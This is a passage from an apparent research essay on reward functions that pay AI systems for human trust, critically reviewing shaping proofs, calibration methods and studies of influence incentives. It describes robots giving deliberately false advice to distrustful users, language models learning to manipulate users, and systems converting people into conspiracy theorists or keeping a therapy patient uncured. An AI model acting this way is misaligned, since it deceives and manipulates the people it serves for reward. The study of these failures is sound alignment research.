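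γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. Over three rounds, with later payments discounted as usual, the total is

(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + γ²(γΦ₄ − Φ₃) = γ³Φ₄ − Φ₁.

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. After N rounds, only γᴺ · Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains. If Φ measures trust, a robot gets nothing for losing trust and winning it back.

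The robot's choices can't affect Φ(start). In a task that goes on forever, discounting shrinks the end term to nothing, and Ng and colleagues proved that the extra reward then leaves the best policy unchanged. In a mission with a last site, the end term remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this term can make a system prefer the wrong goal, and recommends setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. Doing that here would return the robot to its original policy, including its false advice. In their 2023 paper, Guo and colleagues deliberately keep the end term to reward the robot for the trust that remains when the mission ends.

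They then limit how much task reward the robot will sacrifice for it. Let V be the expected task reward, π* the policy that is best for the task alone, and π′ the policy that is best once the trust payments are included. Since π′ has the highest combined total, and Φ(start) is the same for both,

V(π′) + γᴺΦ(end under π′) ≥ V(π*) + γᴺΦ(end under π*),

where the end potentials are averages over chance outcomes. Rearranging gives

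V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ γᴺ [Φ(end under π′) − Φ(end under π*)].

This means the robot gives up task points only if the trust reward makes up for them. If the designer scales Φ so that the right-hand side can never exceed ε, the robot can't lose more than ε task points. The designer can therefore set a limit on how many task points the robot may give up for trust, which is easier than guessing a weight.

Any bonus with a known maximum has a similar limit. The bonuses in the 2021 study, for example, can add up to at most about 92 points over the 15 sites before discounting. The advantage of a potential is that the limit depends only on where trust can end, no matter how often it rises and falls.

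For the search mission, Guo and colleagues make Φ proportional to α. Putting their formula into the sum above gives a total trust payment of

ε · (share of advice that was right) − c · α₁,

where α₁ is the starting value of α and c is a constant. A robot that is right at every site earns ε more than one that is always wrong. In this mission the new reward is thus quite similar to the old one, since both pay for each correct recommendation. The difference is mainly in the timing. The 2021 bonus almost disappears by the end, while the 2023 payment is worth the same at every site after discounting, including the last. Going round in circles was never profitable under either reward, because every success raises trust in this model and the robot doesn't have to lose any first.

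The 2023 simulations again assumed a reverse-psychology person and a danger of 6% at the first site. With ε = 0, the robot's recommendation at that site reversed where trust crossed 0.5. With ε = 30, the robot gave honest advice over a somewhat wider range of starting points, and with ε = 300, it did so over most of them. The task loss stayed within ε in each case.

The 2021 figures show why an ε of 30 was too small. For a person who starts at 0.33, honest advice throughout loses about 110 points more than the manipulative policy, or roughly 58 after discounting. Honest advice is right about 75% of the time and false advice about 25%, so switching to honesty earns only half of ε. By this rough calculation, ε has to be near 120 before the switch is worthwhile. That is a large allowance for a mission that loses about 420 points in total after discounting, so the guarantee is correspondingly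 weak.

### Why distrustful people became more valuable

As ε grew, the combined value of the mission (task reward plus reward for gaining trust) became higher when trust started low than when it started high. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because a low start leaves more trust to gain.

The formula for the total reward suggests a simpler explanation. The part the robot can influence, ε times the share of correct advice, has the same maximum wherever the person starts. But the formula also subtracts c · α₁, which is larger for someone who starts with more good experience. If the mission has 15 sites, as in 2021, and ε is 300, the total is 386 points lower for a person who starts with α = 100 than for one who starts with α = 50, whatever the robot does.

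Within a mission this has no effect, since the robot can't choose where trust starts. It would matter if a system could choose its partners, because distrustful people would appear to offer more reward. It would also matter if a system could influence people before the reward period began. For instance, if a company rewarded its assistant for how much each customer's trust improved over a month, the assistant would have a reason to make a bad impression just before the month started.

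### Being right and giving good advice

The two papers by Guo and colleagues are based entirely on simulations. The simulated person's trust rises only when the robot's advice matches what was at the site, so a robot rewarded for gaining trust has to give correct advice. The designer could get the same behaviour by rewarding correct advice instead of trust.

Real trust has other sources, such as the confident tone in the earlier example. Suppose the robot could add 10 to α by sounding confident. The 2023 reward would give it points for that just as it does for a correct recommendation, which is worth 20 points with ε = 300 and 15 sites. The bound would still hold, because it limits the loss of task reward, regardless of how the robot gains trust. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trust model is mainly about ability and leaves out a person's view of the robot's benevolence and integrity.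 Finding out that a robot has been giving false advice might damage exactly those views.

Even within the model, good advice can count as wrong. Suppose an unprotected person who meets a threat loses 1,000 health points instead of 100. Protective gear is then worth wearing whenever the chance of a threat is above about 4%. At 20%, the robot should clearly recommend it, but four times out of five there will be no threat, the advice will count as wrong and trust will fall. A reward for trust therefore favours telling people to go without gear.

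*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of this in simulations of a search mission. When the robot and the person were both extremely averse to risk, trust was generally low even though they wanted the same thing. The robot based its recommendations on expected costs, while the person judged each one by how it turned out, so the robot looked overcautious.

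### Tests with people

The same research group later studied real participants in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 45 people searched 100 sites in a video-game town with advice from a drone, and reported their trust after each site. The drone's reward included a trust-gaining term, and its planner assumed reverse psychology, meaning that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told. The Beta model predicted people's trust fairly well, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But every participant worked with the same kind of drone, so the experiment can't show what the trust term changed. It also didn't test the reverse-psychology assumption, and Bhat and colleagues recommend trying other models of behaviour.

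They sorted the participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" updated their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" changed theirs too abruptly to predict well, and "disbelievers" kept theirs low throughout. In a larger sample, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reported 91 Bayesian decision makers, 14 oscillators and 25 disbelievers. If these proportions are typical, almost one person in five has persistently low trust, and a robot that assumes reverse psychology would give these people false advice.

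In its next experiments, the group dropped both the reverse-psychology model and the trust term. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 54 students in total, each of whom completed three missions of 40 sites. The planner now assumed that a person who doesn't follow the advice will probably choose what seems best to them. One version of the robot learned how much each person cared about health compared with time and adopted those priorities, while the other two versions kept fixed priorities.

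When the robot started with a good estimate of what people cared about, they trusted all three versions about equally. Without that estimate, average trust was 0.65 for the version that adapted and 0.42 and 0.45 for the others. People also made the choice the adaptive version recommended at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the other versions. But teams with the adaptive version did not perform significantly better, even by each person's own priorities. Their average performance was better, and with only 24 people in that experiment, a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

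Bhat and colleagues analyse the same 24 people in their 2024 chapter. They think that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and that the adaptive robot gained trust by recommending what they would have done anyway. Its advice was at least sincere, since it had adopted the participants' priorities. But a robot rewarded for the trust these people reported could have received much the same reward by predicting each person's choice and recommending that.

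## How the right level of trust is chosen

A reward for gaining trust treats every increase as an improvement. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) makes the standard argument against this, which is that too much trust leads people to *misuse* automation and too little leads them to *disuse* it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, did not step in when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Since both errors are harmful, trust should match what the automation can do.

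Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two properties that trust should have. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability, and *specificity* is how closely that trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on half of its answers and 50% of the time on the rest. A user who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is calibrated on average but can't tell which half to check.

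### Paying for trust to reach a target

In their 2023 paper, Guo and colleagues also describe a version of their trust payment for calibration. The designer picks a level t*, and the extra reward in each round has to satisfy

extra reward ≥ 0 if |new trust − t*| ≤ |old trust − t*|,

extra reward < 0 otherwise.

The robot earns reward when trust moves toward the target level, t*, from above or below. Guo and colleagues simulated only the version that raises trust, and they give no rule for choosing t*.

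The simplest potential for this purpose is Φ = −k · |trust − t*|, where k is a constant. It meets the condition only roughly, since discounting makes it pay a little for very small moves away from the target too. As before, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total payment over N rounds is

k · |starting trust − t*| − γᴺ · k · |final trust − t*|.

The robot can affect only the second term. It would earn the same trust reward for keeping trust at t* throughout the 15-site search mission as for leaving trust far from t* for 14 sites and reaching t* at the last one. But the person has to decide at every site whether to follow the robot's advice. A designer could instead penalize the distance from t* at every site, though the number of task points the robot might give up for trust would then grow with the length of the mission.

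The model uses a single number, trust, for both the simulated person's estimate of the robot's accuracy and their probability of following its advice. The obvious choice of t* in that mission is 0.75, the accuracy of a robot with perfect information about the danger. A person at 0.75 estimates that accuracy correctly but disregards the robot at a quarter of the sites, when they would do better to follow it every time.

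How much someone should rely on a system depends on the stakes as well as on its accuracy. In the table-clearing task, letting the robot carry the fish can is worthwhile if its chance of success is above two-thirds, while the threshold for the wine glass is three-quarters. If the true chance is 70% for both, a person who estimates it correctly should let the robot take the can but stop it from taking the glass.

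The right level of trust also depends on the person's own ability. In the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, where people first worked alone, laypeople answered 67% of the science questions correctly and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right. The main version of the AI assistant was right about 71% of the time. The doctors therefore had less reason to defer to it than the laypeople did, even if both groups judged its accuracy correctly.

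People's reported trust can already reflect some of these considerations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, 11% of whom said they adjust their trust to the situation. One participant trusted a language model's information "100%" when a mistake would be acceptable, but 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The model is presumably no less accurate when the stakes are high, so this person seems to be reporting how willing they are to rely on it. A reward that pushed both figures toward the same t* would discourage the sensible habit of relying on the model less when mistakes matter more.

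The choice of target may also depend on who sets it. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company making an assistant for clinicians may worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance, because over-reliance could leave the company liable. That company might prefer a t* below the assistant's true accuracy, while a company that earned money from each use would presumably prefer one above it. According to the argument from misuse and disuse, both errors do harm, but the argument doesn't provide a way to weigh one against the other. The developer who chooses t* usually bears only part of the harm from either.

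### When a means becomes an end

In Lee and See's argument, trust is useful because it leads people to rely on automation when they should. Rewarding trust directly treats it as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can have very bad results.

The example has three states. In the *common state*, the system earns nothing, and attempts to leave usually fail. A successful attempt leads to the *instrumental goal*, where the system loses 1 point per step and can either stay or move on to the *terminal goal*. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and an attempt to leave the common state works 1% of the time. A round trip then takes about 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental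 goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The instrumental goal still has a high *value* (expected future reward) because the terminal goal is only one step away. Suppose the designer's reward is 95% true reward and 5% value. The instrumental goal then yields about 3.9 points per step and a round trip only about 1.0, so a system that maximizes this reward will stay at the instrumental goal forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed share of value, however small, once M is large enough and the exit from the common state is rare enough.

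They identify two conditions that make this failure likely. The states with high reward must be hard to revisit, and some states with high value but low reward must be easy to revisit. Trust could meet both conditions. Someone might make an important decision with an assistant's help only a few times a year, but the assistant could earn a small reward for their trust every day. Over a year, the daily rewards might add up to more than the reward from the decisions.

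One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute at first, and then for longer. A reward model trained on therapists' transcripts might learn to reward the short periods themselves. The AI therapist could then keep asking for short periods and never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient would stop coming and the AI would get no more reward.

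It is not clear how far the result applies to trust. The theorem covers only the three-state example, in which the system has to give up the terminal goal to stay where it is. An assistant can usually keep someone's trust and help them decide well. The two aims conflict mainly when good help lowers trust, such as when the assistant should admit that its last answer was wrong. The experimental evidence that Marklund and colleagues cite comes from video games. In one case, a program playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on its way to a key and stayed there. A potential-based reward like the one Guo and colleagues use avoids this particular problem, because holding trust at a high level brings no extra reward.

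A designer can also make this mistake without writing a trust term. Designers usually train reward models as if people compare two short pieces of behaviour only by what happens in them. But people may also consider what is likely to happen next, and Marklund and colleagues show that a standard reward model can then learn value instead of reward. If raters preferred replies that inspire confidence because they expected the confidence to be useful later, the reward model could learn to reward confidence whether or not it turned out to be useful.

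### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a more basic objection, originally about public institutions, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work. She argues that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and give people evidence for judging whether to trust them. They should not simply aim for more trust, because trusting dishonest or incompetent people is a mistake. For an AI system, this suggests that developers should work on accuracy and honesty, which they control, and leave the level of trust to the user. A reward with a target level of trust reverses this, because it specifies what the user should conclude before they have seen any evidence.

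People can make bad decisions with a trustworthy system if they trust it too little or too much. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments all worked with the same simulated assistant. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers did not assign levels of trust at random, so trust may not have caused all of these differences. Still, making the assistant more accurate would probably not have stopped distrustful doctors from ignoring it.

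O'Neill could answer that these doctors needed better evidence about the assistant, which she already calls for. That seems right, but the developer still has to measure what users think, because the only way to find out whether evidence is usable is to check what people believe after they have seen it. However, the developer can check whether those beliefs are accurate without deciding in advance how much users should trust the assistant.

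### Tying the target to the truth

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot with a reward of this type. The robot and a person collect items on a shopping list, and neither knows at first what the other can pick up. Besides the task reward, the robot earns a calibration reward at every step for the overlap between the person's beliefs about its abilities and its true abilities. For an action that either succeeds or fails, the overlap is

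1 − |believed chance of success − true chance of success|.

This is a target-level reward whose target is the robot's real ability. It has a separate target for each action, so the robot can't make up for a false belief about one item with a true belief about another, as the bottle-dropping robot in effect did.

In a study with 28 people, four of whom the researchers later excluded, the robot could not pick up small packets of sweets, but it could show this by hovering its arm above them. People who worked with this robot scored higher over the last three of five rounds than people who worked with a standard robot (p = 0.002), and they reported more trust at the end (p = 0.04). Their beliefs about what the robot could do also became more accurate over the rounds. The standard robot lacked both the calibration reward and any model of what the person could do, so the study doesn't show how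 much the calibration reward contributed.

Lee and colleagues could use this formula because they knew the robot's true chance of success. Developers of a language model usually know only whether a given answer turned out to be right. If they put 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one in place of the true chance, the reward would favour overconfidence. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, a user who puts its chance of being right at 80% has an average error of 0.32, compared with only 0.2 for a user who puts it at 100%.

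Squaring the error fixes this. If the true chance is q and the reader believes p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when p equals q. If the truth is 70%, a reader who believes 70% has an expected error of 0.21. A reader led to believe 90% has an expected error of

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

A rule that gives the best expected score only to the true probability is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. False confidence scored highest under the first section's fixed target of 0.9, but here it lowers the expected score by 0.04. The designer doesn't have to choose a target or even know the true accuracy. If an update reduced the assistant's accuracy to 50%, the belief with the best expected score would also move to 50%.

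The rule also rewards resolution, which here means trusting more reliable answers more than less reliable ones. An assistant might be right 90% of the time on half of its answers and 50% of the time on the rest. If users have 70% confidence in every answer, their expected squared error is 0.21. If the assistant tells them which answers are in each half, and they adjust their confidence to 90% and 50%, the average falls to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17.

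Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a language model on this principle. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer, which is another strictly proper rule. In the example above, it gives an expected score of −0.61 to the reader who believes 70% and −0.76 to the one who believes 90%.

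In the first training step, the researchers sampled many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and had a larger model combine them into a summary that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. They then trained the small model to write such summaries directly. In the second step, they applied the reward, using another model in place of a human reader.

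The researchers then tested the new model on people, whom they told to ignore any prior knowledge. The main measure was *calibration error*, the average gap between how sure readers were and how often they were right. It was 0.116 with the new model and 0.404 with a model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 60%. The first training step had already reduced the error to 0.163, so most of the improvement came before the reader-based reward.

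The method worked less well on questions less like those used in training. On biomedical questions, with a simulated reader, its calibration error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model trained only on correctness. In biographies, the new model also got more of its claims right, but Band and colleagues attribute some of this to the claims being less precise. A reward for accurate beliefs doesn't require those beliefs to be very informative, except about the questions used in training.

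Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a cruder reward based on whether a listener accepts an answer. They generated ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and gave them to a second language model, which played the listener. They blanked out the answer itself so that the listener had to judge how confident the rest sounded. They then trained the first model to prefer some outcomes to others, in this order:

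1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it.
2. The answer is right and the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong and the listener accepts it.

Five people tested one of the models before and after training, on questions whose answers they didn't know. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the model before it was trained and 17 of 41 afterward. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The trained model hedged more and said "I don't know" more often, even though none of the training examples did so. With only five people and fewer than 80 questions for each model, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the measured effect is fairly large and in the right direction.

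The ranking still requires a designer to judge which mistakes are worse. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues treated a wrong answer that the listener accepts as worse than a right answer that the listener rejects, and they say that this may not suit every application. But this choice is easier to defend than a choice of t*, because people can argue about it without knowing anything about the model.

Both methods remove the incentive to make people overconfident, but neither checks how the model makes them confident. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' model was right, it sometimes used a more authoritative tone. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The listener ends up with a true belief but no reason for it, and the training would reward an invented reason just as much if it convinced the listener.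 Both methods also need questions with known answers, so they can't directly train a model to give calibrated advice about, say, whether to leave a job.

### Adapting the help to a person's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's system instead uses the person's trust to decide what help to give, and earns no reward for changing that trust. Each participant answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned which answer was correct and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses.

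Besides the warnings for people with high trust, the researchers tested supporting explanations for people with low trust. When a participant's last rating was below 5, the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer, and the participant had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In those cases, people rejected correct advice 13–31% less often, and their final decisions were 10–19% more accurate. When the assistant gave explanations regardless of trust, the doctors' decisions became less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and stop believing them.

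A smaller experiment replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each condition. The results for moments of low or high trust were similar:

| | Same help for everyone | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct (trust below 5 or above 8) | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice that people rejected (trust below 5) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
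| Wrong advice that people accepted (trust above 8) | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The researchers chose the thresholds of 5 and 8 by finding the levels of trust at which an earlier group of participants made poor decisions about the advice. This is a better basis for a target than accuracy alone because it accounts for how people with a given level of trust behave. But the thresholds probably depend on the task and on how good people are at it. Srinivasan and Thomason say that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

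The explanations are also one-sided, since distrustful users see only reasons for the answer and trusting users see only reasons against it. With distrustful users, the assistant argued for its answer even when the answer was wrong. Showing only one side probably isn't manipulation in the sense used here if the reasons are real and the user can weigh them, but users might reasonably object if they found out later. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. A user who knew this could report a trust of 9 whenever they wanted to hear the case against an answer.

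## When a reward gives a system reason to change the person judging it

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for whether a reward gives a system reason to influence someone. The test needs only a diagram of what affects what. The diagram has nodes for the system's decision, the reward and the things in between, with an arrow wherever one of these directly affects another.

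### The path through the person's mind

The diagram *admits* an incentive to control an intermediate variable, such as a user's opinions, if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to that variable and on to the reward. In one example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks that earn reward. The system might therefore gain by changing the opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

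When a reward includes a term for a person's mental state, that state affects the reward by definition. The system can then influence its reward through the person's state unless nothing it does affects that state, which is hardly possible for a chatbot or for a robot that works beside someone. Even without a trust term, the table-clearing robot could influence its reward through the person's trust, because trust affected when the person intervened. A proxy measure can also let a system influence its reward without changing the mental state the proxy is meant to measure. For example, a robot rewarded for smiles could learn to prompt polite ones without affecting the person's mood.

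"Admits" means only that some system with this diagram has the incentive. To check a particular system, Everitt and colleagues ask whether the reward would change if the person had the state that a different decision would have produced, with everything else unchanged. The system has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, this would change the expected reward.

In the first section's worked example, an honest record and a confident tone both brought trust to the target of 0.7 and earned a reward of 0. If trust were instead at the level that doing nothing would have left, the reward would be −0.04, so the assistant has an influence incentive. The test gives the same result for the honest and dishonest methods. The assistant also has an incentive under this test when the user's trust starts at 0.7 and the assistant could push it away from that level, because keeping trust unchanged can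 also be valuable.

The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know where the arrows go. It also describes what the best policies would do, and training may never find those policies, though sometimes it does. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a language model that learned to manipulate some users after training on thumbs-up feedback. Whether a system intends an outcome is a separate question, though in the formal account of *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), it can do so only if the same kind of path runs through that outcome.

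### A judge who can change

So far the person's state has been one part of the world that affects the reward, but it can also determine how the person scores everything else. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It replaces the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a family of reward functions, R_θ. Here θ is the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, and so change the scores that later actions get.

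Their main example is Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on his state:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The values for doing nothing come from a second example, about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

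Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score from Bob's state at that step. This is *real-time reward*, and it is roughly what a recommender gets when it learns from clicks. Over a horizon of H steps, showing conspiracy theories every time earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

while doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and with three they are 100 and 30, so the influence pays at any horizon above two. The threshold would be the same if doing nothing were worth 0, except that two steps would be a tie. (An appendix to the paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which can't be right with these numbers, because a single step of it costs 100.)

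Over ten steps, the system earns 800 if it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, and 100 if it leaves him alone. Bob in his natural state would score the first option at −1,000, because he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he always wants to see them. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could have.

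Real-time reward can favor influencing a person even when the person prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. In another of their examples, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

If those higher scores come from a good mood that makes the person rate everything more generously, the system gets them while giving the person the worse option nine times out of ten. If they reflect real happiness, the objection is weaker, since the person may be better off. Carroll and colleagues would still respect the person's own judgement, which is the same in both states. A system that receives only the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

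### Judging by the person at the start

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the person's initial state:

real-time reward: R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

initial reward: R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁) + R_θ₀(a₂) + …

Here aₜ is the action and θₜ is the person's state at step t. Developers do something like this when they learn a person's preferences once and then train a system on the resulting reward model. Everitt and colleagues suggest a related change for the recommender, which is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts.

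With initial reward, a system that meets Bob in his natural state leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system earns the most reward by showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his natural state, the system would convert him again, regardless of what he then wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories while he still believes them. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences could likewise encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

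Lock-in can also involve keeping someone from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot and a person who cook together in a video game, where each dish needs three onions and one plate. The person can enjoy delivering either item, and comes to like a task more by doing it. Suppose they start out caring only about plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to like onions, since there are three times as many onions to deliver. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to stop the person from ever delivering an onion, even when that would raise the team's score, because they might develop a taste for it and deliver fewer plates. Initial reward prevents the person's new preferences from changing how an action is scored, but those preferences still affect what the person does, so the robot still has a reason to influence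 them.

Rewarding a system according to a person's initial preferences can push the person away from those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he has come to score that life at −10 per step. Under the test of Everitt and colleagues, the system need not have an incentive to change his mind, since the reward comes from his writing and his unhappiness may be only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues do count this as an incentive for influence, which they define as present when every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. That wider definition is useful to a designer who wants to know what will happen to Derek,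 but it doesn't show that the reward came from changing his mind.

A later simulation, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), includes a similar mechanism without any reward of this kind. Each user has an assistant that stores a model of the user's past values, and relying on the assistant pulls the user's current values back toward that model. This pull is an assumption of the simulation, not evidence that real assistants have this effect, but personalization could plausibly slow people's changes of mind in this way.

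### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores they use:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Pays for making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences |
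| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if they change just as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One state that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the system may still influence the person away from it |
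| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. If the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, he looks back and scores that step at 100, compared with 10 if the system does nothing. Influencing him therefore increases the reward even with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with the usual form of RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

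ParetoUD is the most cautious. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable, and a policy qualifies if

expected total score under the policy ≥ expected total score under inaction, for every θ the person could reach.

The system chooses a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy improves on for one of the person's states without being worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because in his natural state he objects to any conspiracy theories. The rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, but would see staying stuck as the worst outcome whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career.

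These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Three of the objectives also require knowing what would have happened without the system, and it isn't clear what inaction means for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is also hard to define for a chatbot, since ignoring a distressed user would affect the user too.

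### What a shorter horizon fixes

With a horizon of one or two steps, a system maximizing real-time reward no longer gains by converting Bob. Slower kinds of influence, such as addiction, also take too long to develop within a short horizon.

A long horizon has the opposite effect, and Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases. Suppose the person has two possible states, actions have certain effects and the influence is irreversible. If the average reward per step is higher after the influence than the best average the system can get without it, then with a long enough horizon every policy that is optimal for real-time reward will influence the person. The initial cost makes no difference in the end, however large it is, because the system pays it only once. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, since he recovers when the system does nothing.)

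However, a short horizon still leaves an incentive to influence users in ways that raise the reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A recommender that optimizes only the immediate reward will keep serving it, while one with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also reward getting users addicted.

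The search-mission robot that assumed reverse psychology had both kinds of incentive. With a horizon of one, it would not have given false advice just to lower people's trust for later sites. It would still have given false advice to people whose trust was below 0.5, because misleading them increased its reward immediately.

There may not be a single threshold. In one of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a designer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

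It can also be hard to know what a system's horizon is. A recommender that picks each video to maximise the predicted watch time for the whole session plans only one choice at a time. But if its developers keep retraining the predictor on the sessions its own choices produced, the policy gradually improves over whole sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, it eventually matches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have produced. They add that real recommenders are messier.

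### Can the mathematics tell good influence from bad?

The personal trainer example has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. A rule that depends only on the scores and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if the right answers differ, no such rule can get both right.

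The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on what the model leaves out. If the description of each case included whether the system had told the person anything false, Bob's case and Diana's would probably differ. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate them, but reply that capturing everything relevant would be very hard in practice. That seems right for a system trained on ratings, because ratings contain very little information about how the system got them. But the argument doesn't show that legitimate influence can never be defined formally, because their model represents only the result of influence, and the definition of manipulation used here depends on the method.

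One commenter on *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, thinks a roughly objective definition is possible, based on infiltration across a person's *Markov blanket*. This is the boundary of variables through which the person and the outside world affect each other. Such a definition would also use information that the scores don't contain. It would presumably need to distinguish infiltration from ordinary persuasion, since a good argument crosses the boundary too.

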